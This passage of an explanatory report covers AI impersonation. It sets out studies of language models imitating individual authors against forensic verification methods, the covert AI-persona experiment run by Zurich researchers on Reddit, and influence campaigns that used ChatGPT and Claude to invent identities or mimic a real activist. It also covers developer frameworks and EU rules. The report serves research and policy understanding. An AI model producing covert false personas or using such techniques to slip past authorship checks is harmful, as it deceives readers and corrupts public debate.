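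Imitation complicates this, because the 3% in the example comes from people who were not trying to imitate anyone. If skilled imitators reached the same resemblance 12% of the time, the likelihood ratio for "Debbie or an imitator" would be 1, and the resemblance would not help distinguish between them. Courts therefore have a practical reason to ask how often a language model can reach it.

### GPT-4o against six verification methods

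In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o imitate private individuals in three kinds of writing: emails by employees of the energy company Enron, text messages and chats by native English speakers, and tweets from Britain. For each kind, they had the model rewrite one person's text in the style of each of the others, using samples of the others' writing.

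The researchers tried four types of prompt. The simplest was a one-sentence request, and another had the model write its own instructions first. A third gave the model a role and a list of linguistic features to watch, and the most elaborate had it draft several plans and texts and vote on the best. The researchers then used six verification methods to compare the results with the real person's writing.

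| Method | What it compares | Result for the imitations |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram tracing | Nine-character sequences that the texts share | Mostly rejected, with varying confidence |
| Ranking-Based Impostors | Whether the disputed text is closer to the known author than to other people | Mostly rejected, but slightly less often than real texts by other people |
| LambdaG | Grammatical patterns | Mostly rejected, but slightly less often than real texts by other people |
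| AdHominem | Learned features | Often undecided, with scores near zero |
| LUAR | Learned features | Rejected more often than real texts by other people |
| STAR | Learned features | Rejected more often, and more confidently, than real texts by other people |

The first three methods worked on texts in which software had replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, but kept punctuation and function words. "The invoice arrived on Monday" becomes something like "The NOUN VERB on NOUN". This masks the subject matter, so two emails cannot match just because both are about invoices.

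No type of prompt was consistently better than the others. Even the elaborate procedure with plans and votes did not reliably beat the one-sentence request, so misunderstanding the task was probably not the model's problem.

Tweets were the easiest imitations to reject and emails the hardest, possibly because formal writing leaves less room for personal habits. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, found a similar pattern with a style embedding that had to pick the real continuation of a text over one by GPT-4o. The embedding was right in 82% of cases overall but only 55% for academic prose, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It was right every time for podcast transcripts, perhaps because GPT-4o's continuations were tidier than transcribed speech.

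Some of the study's choices made the task harder for the model. It had to keep the content of another person's text, so some of that person's style may have survived the rewriting. The researchers also removed greetings and signatures from the emails, and emojis from the chats. These are easy to copy, as the Dutch students showed when nearly all of them reproduced one of Lieke's openings. But the Enron emails have been public for two decades, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training, and it still failed to imitate their authors.

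### Too much variety

LUAR and STAR rejected imitations more often than texts by people who weren't imitating anyone. This seems odd, but it is partly because LUAR did badly on ordinary emails. Its rejection rate for imitated emails was 69% higher than for real emails by other people. A rejection rate can't exceed 100%, so LUAR rejected at most 59% of the real emails and matched at least 41% of them to the wrong author.

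Zeng and Nini offer another explanation, which is that GPT-4o varied its words too much. They cut all the texts to the same length and measured variety in three ways:

- the number of different words divided by the total number of words;
- the size of the text after compression, since repetitive text compresses better;
- entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next word from word frequencies alone.

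Entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of the text that each word makes up. Imagine a writer who ends three emails in four with "cheers" and the rest with "thanks". The entropy of that choice is 0.81 bits. A model that has noticed both words and uses them equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. Both sign-offs are authentic, but the model has lost the writer's preference for one of them.

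The imitations scored higher than the real authors on all three measures in all three kinds of writing. People repeat favourite words and phrases, and n-gram tracing checks for such repetition, so excessive variety is a good explanation for its results. That explanation is less certain for LUAR and STAR, whose learned features are hard to interpret. Zeng and Nini left the model's randomness settings at their defaults and did not test whether the imitations did better with less variety.

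LUAR and STAR may be partly detecting machine-written text. If so, they could correctly reject an imitation because a model wrote it rather than because its style differs from the author's, and they might also reject genuine emails that their author had polished with a chatbot.

GPT-4o was already old when this study came out in March 2026, so the results are good evidence about what a careless impostor could have done in 2024, but much weaker evidence about current models.

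### Six newer models and 100 consistent reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026. They started with 2,144 people who had each written at least six long Amazon reviews, and chose the 100 whose reviews were most alike in style. A model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new review of a different kind of product, once with a simple prompt and once with a complex one that described what to imitate and forbade copying.

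The researchers used a version of LUAR to measure the distance in style between two texts. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two reviews by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the real reviews was below 0.2648, the cut-off that best separated the two groups.

| Model | Success, simple prompt | Success, complex prompt | Sentences copied exactly, simple prompt | Sentences copied exactly, complex prompt |
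|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |

Averaged over the two prompts, Gemini succeeded in 32.5% of cases and Claude in 2.5%. These rates should be compared with how often a review by an unrelated person would also fall below the cut-off. Gupta and Ishihara do not report this, but their averages allow a rough estimate. If the distances are normally distributed, about 7% to 10% of pairs of reviews by different people would pass.

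Gemini therefore succeeded roughly three to five times as often as a stranger who was not trying to imitate the author. Claude succeeded less often than a stranger, and GPT 5.2 never succeeded. The comparison is loose because the estimate for strangers comes from single pairs of reviews by all kinds of reviewers, while each imitation was compared with several reviews by one unusually consistent reviewer. But it agrees with Zeng and Nini's finding that an imitation can be easier to reject than an ordinary text by someone else.

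The same figures show how imitation weakens a pass as evidence of authorship. The 100 reviewers' own reviews all pass, because the researchers selected them that way. A pass is therefore roughly 10 to 14 times as likely for the real reviewer's text as for another reviewer's, but only about three times as likely as for Gemini's imitation. An analyst who ignored the possibility that Gemini wrote the text would greatly overstate the evidence that the reviewer did.

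These reviewers were probably easier to imitate than most people. Even among them, nearly all the models imitated the more consistent ones better, partly because no text can be close to all of someone's reviews if the reviews are far from one another. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference, so it doesn't necessarily make someone safer from imitation. A person with ordinary habits may be easy to imitate if they always write the same way.

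### Copying sentences instead of style

Gemini's success looks less impressive given how much it copied. With the simple prompt, it reproduced 743 sentences exactly, or between three and four per review. Gupta and Ishihara also compared each person's own reviews with one another and found only 58 exact repeats, even though that comparison covered more text.

Some of the copied sentences could go in almost any review, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". In others, Gemini changed only a detail, such as replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in one reviewer's sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". The capitals and rhythm in such sentences are the reviewer's, so a style embedding detects them, but copying them doesn't show that the model could write a new sentence in the same style.

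Gupta and Ishihara also looked for partial copying by comparing three-word sequences. For two sentences, they calculated

J = sequences in both sentences / sequences in either sentence

so that 1 means the sentences share all their sequences and 0 means they share none. They took the closest match for each person and averaged the results. Gemini scored 0.92 with the simple prompt and 0.90 with the complex one, compared with 0.33 for people's own reviews. Every other model scored below the human figure. Gemini repeated its targets far more than they repeated themselves, while the others mostly repeated them less.

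Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's advantage. This is likely, but they did not remove the copied sentences and test the rest. The results also give some reason for doubt, since Gemini copied fewer sentences word for word with the complex prompt than with the other prompt, but succeeded slightly more often. Gemini may also be imitating style to some degree.

In a criminal case, copying could expose an impostor. An analyst who has the victim's emails can search them for sentences from the disputed message. A few repeated sentences prove nothing, because people reuse their own, but four long ones on a single page would be hard to explain. A relative who receives the message is unlikely to make that search and may find a familiar sentence reassuring.

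Neither of these studies used a fine-tuned model or let the model revise its text in response to a verification system. Gupta and Ishihara review earlier research in which more sophisticated attacks succeeded more often.

### What readers accept

Starbuck's emails failed a forensic analysis, but he kept up the deception for years before anyone ran one. Readers don't measure distances between texts, so they may accept an imitation that every verification method rejects.

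*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) compares public figures' real answers with AI imitations. The researchers took 520 answers by panellists on *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other well-known people answer audience questions. They then had GPT-4 Turbo impersonate each panellist and answer the same questions, given only the opening paragraph of that person's Wikipedia article. In June 2024, 948 people in Britain rated real and imitated answers without knowing that AI had written any of them.

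People rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means every difference favours the imitation, the effect was 0.55 when they saw one answer at a time and 0.28 when they saw both together. They preferred the imitations even more strongly for coherence and relevance.

When the researchers attributed a real answer to a randomly chosen public figure, people rated it as less authentic than either the real speaker's answer or the imitation. So they had some idea of what each person would say, and the imitations matched that well.

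The imitations were quite different in style from the real panellists' answers. They hardly ever used phrases such as "I think", which the panellists used often, and their vocabulary was more varied, as in Zeng and Nini's study. They also repeated far more words from the question. An analyst could use all of these differences to identify the imitations, but readers still preferred them.

The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because the panellists had answered live on television and a transcript of live speech rarely reads as well as a prepared answer. Some participants said so once they learned about the AI. An answer also counted as "authentic" if the speaker could plausibly have said it, so an authentic answer could still misreport what a politician thinks. Raters judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answer. The researchers examined 50 of these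 and found that 13 took a different position, and they estimate that about 13% of all the imitations did so.

Most readers know a politician only as a public figure, whereas friends know how someone writes to them. Wellyanto and colleagues used friends as judges, but ran too few rounds to show whether their AI system was more convincing than a human impostor or less convincing than the real man. In the ten rounds played, friends preferred the system to human impostors 70% of the time. If that were the true rate, the study would need about 47 rounds for an 80% chance of showing that it was above half.

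The friends' explanations are more informative than the scores. Five of the seven who chose the system over the real man said they relied on style. Those who had doubts often mentioned behaviour. One had called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, although the real man "would've pushed back". Another recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The system was shown the same exchange but did not join in. The verification methods above would miss both clues because they compare only how texts are written.

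Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier project, IMPersona, in which people chatted with a model imitating someone they knew. The best version fooled them 44.4% of the time. Abbas reports that the best predictors of whether people noticed the imitation were how often they texted the real person and whether they had used AI before.

### From one person to a group

A model that cannot reproduce one reviewer's style may still be able to write like some reviewer. In Gupta and Ishihara's measurements, two real reviewers were on average 0.371 apart and Claude's imitations were 0.377 from the people they imitated, so Claude was about as far from its target as one real reviewer is from another. This is a failure if the text has to pass as a particular person's, but an invented reviewer only needs to be as different from real reviewers as they are from each other.

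GPT 5.2's imitations had an average distance of 0.449, which is more than real reviewers usually differ from one another. When the researchers plotted all the texts, most of GPT 5.2's lay apart from the human ones. The model would probably have trouble passing this kind of test even as an invented reviewer. The same reasoning should apply to the Akron pensioner, though nobody has measured how much the writing of real Akron pensioners varies.

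Failure against forensic verification is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot impersonate a member of a group. The mistakes are more likely to be common to both tasks. Starbuck noticed a conspicuous feature, used it too much and missed the grammar behind it. People and models make the same mistakes when they imitate dialects. Excessive variety should also be a sign of imitation, because a real pensioner has favourite phrases, even if we don't know what they are. But posts that never repeat a phrase would be evidence that a model wrote them, not that the account's stated age or home town is false.

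Copying is harder to catch when a model imitates a group rather than one person. An analyst can search one author's emails for a borrowed sentence, but there is no complete collection of what people in Akron have written. A sentence copied from a real local's post could make an invented user more convincing, and nobody would notice the copying unless they happened to find the original.

### The trend across models

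The studies of GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro used different kinds of writing, different tasks and different standards of success, so GPT-4o's failure and Gemini's 32.5% cannot show that models are getting better at imitating individuals. Much of Gemini's advantage also probably came from copying. There is no sign of progress within OpenAI's models either, since verification methods mostly rejected GPT-4o's imitations and GPT 5.2 never succeeded.

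Other evidence suggests some improvement in writing like people in general, which a model can achieve without getting better at imitating a particular author. Mikros cites research on Japanese texts in which OpenAI's o1 was closer to human writing than the earlier GPT-4o. In Mikros's own work on literary authors, GPT-4o's imitations of an author resembled one another but remained distinguishable from the author's real texts.

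The uncertainty matters legally because, as Mikros explains, American federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. An error rate measured on ordinary human writing does not apply to imitations, and one measured on GPT-4o's imitations may not hold for a later model.

Gupta and Ishihara call their results a snapshot and recommend repeating such tests regularly. Researchers could have each new model imitate the same 100 reviewers, keep the cut-off at 0.2648 and count successes with and without the copied sentences. They could also ask people to imitate them. Neither verification study included human imitators, so we don't know whether any of these models would have done better than Jamie Starbuck.

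## Invented identities in use: Reddit and covert influence campaigns

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted arguments written by language models. Over four months the researchers posted 1,783 comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

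### The Zurich experiment

The researchers wanted to test how well models could change people's minds outside a laboratory. They chose the forum because its members publicly mark comments that have changed their view. Models wrote all the comments, and the researchers checked each one for harmful content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a separate model read users' posting histories and guessed their age, race, gender, location and politics, so that the replies could appeal to them. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

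The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that members of this forum had asked for arguments against their views. The university at first told the moderators that the project gave important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

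Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared it would do lasting damage to the forum, since members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The moderators objected to the false identities in particular. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

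Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the researchers. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also said that its ethics committee had advised the team to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The researchers decided not to publish, and the public link to their draft stopped working.

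### Why the experiment says little about identity

Forum members did not know about the experiment, so the researchers could not ask them whether they believed the claimed identities. A reader may be persuaded by an argument while doubting that a Black man wrote it, or may believe that he did and not care. The moderators did not notice the experiment while it was running, but this is weak evidence that the identities were convincing, because nearly everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. The identities also rested largely on statements such as "I am a black man", which any human impostor could have written.

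The researchers did not randomly choose whether to post each argument with or without a claimed identity, so their results can't show whether the claim made a comment more persuasive. Comparing the comments that claimed an identity with those that didn't could mislead. Suppose people who post about personal matters change their minds 20% of the time and people who post about economics do so 10% of the time, whoever answers them. If a model claims personal experience only in the personal discussions, those comments will look twice as persuasive even if the claim has no effect.

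The comparison with human commenters has the same weakness. The models' comments may have done better because they were longer, better organised or tailored to the recipient. Human commenters also choose which posts to answer, and may have answered different ones from the models. The draft's result is therefore evidence that the whole system was persuasive on this forum, where people volunteer to have their minds changed. It is unknown how much posing as a survivor or a Black man contributed.

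A less deceptive experiment could have answered this. Researchers could have told volunteers that some comments were false, shown them the same argument under different claimed identities, and asked members of the relevant groups which identities they believed.

### Comments on American technology policy

The people behind covert influence campaigns do not publish their methods, and most of what is known about their use of language models comes from the companies that run the models. In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, produced comments and images claiming that new AI data centres were raising electricity prices for ordinary families. Chinese-speaking users also asked ChatGPT for slogans and cartoons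 attacking President Trump's trade and technology policies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).

The campaigns had little reach, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). They also required little skill at impersonation, because a complaint about electricity prices only has to look like it came from someone who pays an electricity bill, and many real Americans were making the same complaint.

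### The International Burke Institute

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a more elaborate campaign, which very likely came from Russia. Its operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" was favourable to Russia and critical of Western countries. They used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts and comments, most of them in English, and told it to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Some posts appeared under the institute's name and others under what looked like ordinary users' accounts.

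OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author. The site credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science whose name resembles that of one of the real authors. Jessica Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the site's list of experts included at least three current or former Council members and that none of the three had heard of the institute.

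Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, thinks AI let the operators promote the institute without the language mistakes that once gave such campaigns away. OpenAI did find mistakes in other parts of the operation. An article about Germany, which OpenAI's models had not written, referred to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that government the traffic-light coalition, after its parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". An English or German writer would be unlikely to use that phrase, but a machine translation from Russian could easily produce it. A Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

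These slips resemble the leakage Grant and MacLeod found in human impostors, whose own habits showed through the imitation. Operators can use a model to remove such traces only from the text they give it, and an invented organisation needs a website, profiles and channel descriptions as well as posts.

OpenAI first investigated the posts, which led it to the website and the rest of the operation. It shared its findings with Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Brandt reports that Meta also found the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic platforms. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, and its website stayed online. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not establish their relationship with the operators in Russia.

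Most of the posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts and communities where it started, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

### A research centre and seven journalists

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations, a Russian one it named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it named "Bogus Bylines". Both used apparently independent organisations or authors to hide who was behind the material.

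The Russian operators ran a Social Research Center in Latin America, apparently through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local researchers who seem not to have known they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own genuine work. These researchers could give a convincing account of themselves because they believed it and had no false identity to maintain.

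The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They also claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in emails to schools in Peru, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

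That reaction helped give the operation a rating of Category 5, the highest OpenAI had given any campaign it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating is weak evidence of how well a model can impersonate anyone. A fake email from an education authority needs official phrasing and a plausible address, and its recipients may comply without knowing how the supposed sender normally writes. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

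The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American freelancers. They drafted articles in English, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran, and had ChatGPT compare them with a publication's submission guidelines and suggest changes. ChatGPT then wrote the email to the editor. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also wrote a professional biography for one of the journalists. Several of the seven had social media profiles, so an editor who searched for one of their names would find a face, a biography and earlier articles.

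Between July 2025 and October 2026, the operators placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. NPR, citing NBC News, reports that the Britain-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

A column by one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and did not check who Hoskins was, because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception, and tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Location information on Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to Iran, so a quick check might have raised doubts.

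Mina points out that the articles' arguments were not necessarily false. An Iranian writer and an American one can make the same criticism of American policy, but readers may give it more weight if they think the writer shares their nationality.

### Imitating a real activist

Mina also describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 investigation in which an Iran-related operator impersonated a real Iranian activist. The operator gave Claude about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts, told it to imitate his writing, and used the results in conversations with people who did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted impersonator.

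This is far more material than the three reviews per person that Gupta and Ishihara gave their models, and it shows that operators sometimes collect the real writing needed for a close imitation. The deception worked at least well enough for the conversations to take place, but that doesn't show whether it would have fooled the activist's friends.

### Language, credibility, accounts and audience

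The table compares the campaigns that OpenAI rated. The Iranian operators ran two kinds of activity, which OpenAI rated separately.

| Campaign | False identities | Main use of ChatGPT | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute (Russia) | An expert institute, ordinary users | Posts and comments | 3 (low end) |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | A research centre and its "Mia Clark", an education authority | Internal reports | 5 |
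| Bogus Bylines (Iran), articles | Seven journalists | Editing articles, writing to editors | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran), comments | Social media users | Comments in English and Persian | 2 |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because they share the same operators, period and model supplier. The articles reached established outlets, while the comments drew few likes, views or replies. If fluent English had been the main obstacle, ChatGPT should have helped with both. Unlike the comments, the articles had an editor with an audience. The comparison is imperfect because a long, revised article is a different product from a batch of comments.

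OpenAI sees the same pattern in the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny. Campaigns that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Michigan Public reported in 2024 that, according to Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, AI helped such groups write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

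Language still mattered when an editor had to accept an article. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text that felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. This is an informed opinion that nobody has tested by sending the same editors the unedited drafts, but it fits the earlier evidence that a model helps most when an impostor writes in a second language.

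The journalists were also easy for a model to impersonate. Opinion columns use standard edited English, which models produce by default, and editors don't expect local dialect in a freelancer's column. Hoskins never had to use a local term like "devil strip", change his style when talking to a neighbour, or say which rubber plant his father had worked at.

Credibility was harder to produce than language, and in each of the larger campaigns the operators took it from real people or organisations. The Burke Institute used real scholars' names and work, the Russian research centre employed real researchers, and the invented journalists relied on the reputation of the outlets that published them. A Florida publisher trusted PeaceVoice because of years of dealings with it, and a model cannot give Hoskins that history, though it can write his biography in seconds.

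Getting accounts was a smaller obstacle while the campaigns lasted. The Russian and Iranian operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and opened profiles on several platforms. The accounts became a weakness once investigators examined them, because OpenAI could see the operators' prompts in Russian or Persian as well as the finished text, which is all a newspaper editor could see. Dark Clark's operators described their work to ChatGPT to get their reports written, and Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught.

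None of these measures of reach shows an effect on opinion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their influence on public opinion as an open question. Her examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor at a Russian state outlet in Moldova who used it to mass-produce articles. Neither had to pass as someone else to benefit from the model. OpenAI is similarly restrained about the October operations, which it says "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

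### Campaigns that nobody has exposed

Researchers can study only exposed campaigns, which may not be typical. Suppose 50 of 100 campaigns are careless and 50 are careful, and investigators expose 80% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. They will find 40 careless campaigns and 5 careful ones, so about nine in ten exposed campaigns will be careless, compared with half of all campaigns.

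The way companies look for campaigns makes this worse. OpenAI can investigate accounts that use ChatGPT, but an operator who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no prompts for a developer to read. The posts themselves are weaker evidence, because AI-text detectors are much less reliable on short posts than on long documents. The Zurich comments came to light because the researchers told the moderators about them, which a covert operator would not have done.

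Companies also choose which cases to publish. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are the most notable and novel ones it found between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic states that they are not typical misuse. This selection biases the evidence in the opposite direction from the first problem, since dull failures go unreported. Hidden campaigns could therefore be more skilful than the known ones, or so unsuccessful that nobody had a reason to look for them. The known cases also lag behind the technology, since none of Anthropic's involved its most capable models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

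## How AI developers and lawmakers treat the capability

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the campaigns they exposed mainly by banning accounts that broke their usage rules. Large developers also have safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test models for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what they will do if a model has one. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google's lists impersonation separately, so it can be covered only as part of persuasion or manipulation, and the two companies changed their approaches to those in opposite ways in 2025.

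### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk and graded each from low to critical: persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three tracked categories, which don't include persuasion. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company stopped evaluating it specifically.

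OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will handle persuasion through other measures, including its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was not even on OpenAI's list of risks to research further, and that other developers' frameworks had never included it.

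For impersonation, the main effect is on timing. OpenAI tests tracked abilities before it releases a model, whereas misuse investigations begin after the misuse has occurred.

OpenAI was still using the 2025 version on 1 September 2026, applying it to a new model in *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way by then, but the reason was the model's hacking ability.

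In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and this one does cover harmful manipulation. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, this category includes influence campaigns and election interference, and the framework relies on safeguards around the model and continued monitoring as well as checks before release.

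### Google adds a manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its interactions in high-stakes situations, making severe harm more likely. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to judge from a written safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

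A model could impersonate people very well without reaching this threshold. People who read columns by the journalists Iran invented never interacted with a model. A romance scammer's victim might interact with one, but one victim's losses are not severe harm on the scale Google means, although the combined losses of many thousands of victims could be. The 2026 version also introduced lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Google set these for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation, so the framework has no obvious place for large numbers of small frauds.

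Google's tests do not measure impersonation either. A company representative told Axios in 2025 that its new manipulation evaluations included human participants, and Google DeepMind (2026) presented the study by Akbulut and colleagues as part of this work. That study did not test whether anyone took the model for a member of a particular group. No developer seems to have published a test of whether its models can pass as members of a social group or people from a region. The closest tests are academic, such as the study in which Sandoval and colleagues collected ratings from Black Americans.

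### Anthropic's rules against false identities

Anthropic's rules for customers cover false identities. The rules on this used to be spread over sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic collected them in a new section on deceptive activity that took effect on 12 November 2026, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from building tools for "scaled impersonation" and from creating fake personas or accounts to mislead people about where a message comes from, how widely people hold a view, or whether they are talking to a human. Businesses that offer a chatbot to the public must tell users that it is an AI. The rules on disinformation, which also ban fake personas, make an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

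These rules restrict how customers use the text and don't limit how convincingly Claude may write as, for example, a pensioner from Akron. A novelist may publish the pensioner's comment in a book, but a company that posts it on a real forum to oppose a new bus route breaks the rules, even if the dialect is unconvincing.

Deception for a legitimate purpose is harder to classify. Anthropic exempts authorised security research from its rules on hacking, but it has no similar exemption for research on impersonation. The Zurich experiment on Reddit would clearly break the current rules. An experiment like the Finnish one, where the judges know that one of their two partners is a machine, probably wouldn't, though a researcher might want to ask Anthropic first. Undercover police have no general exemption either, although Anthropic may adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers.

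Anthropic's older guidance for agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) prohibits impersonating individuals "without their consent". Wellyanto could consent to an imitation of himself, but a consent requirement is hard to apply to a regional identity because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone in Akron.

### What European law requires of text

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess, which explains why that risk appears in OpenAI's legal framework. But the code covers manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, so a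 scam that targets one person by impersonating their grandson is outside its scope.

Article 50 of the Act sets separate transparency duties for a much wider range of systems. Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed more time for existing systems to start marking their output, so their deadline for that duty may be later.

| Duty | Who must comply | Does it cover text? | Weakness against an impostor |
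|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that a person is talking to an AI | Developer of the system | Yes, in direct conversations | A human can pass on the model's words |
| Mark output so that software can recognise it | Developer of the system | Yes, except for minor editing help | Marks in short or reworded text may not survive |
| Label deepfakes | Person or organisation using the system | No, only images, audio and video | The impostor can leave off the label |
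| Label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Person or organisation using the system | Only text of this kind | The impostor can leave off the label, and edited text may not need one |

The two labelling duties apply to the impostor, who has strong reasons to ignore them. The other two can work without the impostor's cooperation because they apply to developers, but only if the impostor uses a compliant developer's system.

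Even if everyone complied fully with Article 50, readers would learn only that a machine produced the text, not who is behind it. The columns by the invented journalists might not have needed a label in Europe, because the Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A real Akron pensioner who has a chatbot write a blog post about the city budget might need to label it. Article 50 places no duty on someone who writes every word themselves and lies about being from Akron.

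The Act covers synthetic voices better, but not completely. Its definition of a deepfake requires resemblance to existing people, places or events, so it includes a clone of a real Dundonian's voice but may not include the voice of an invented one.

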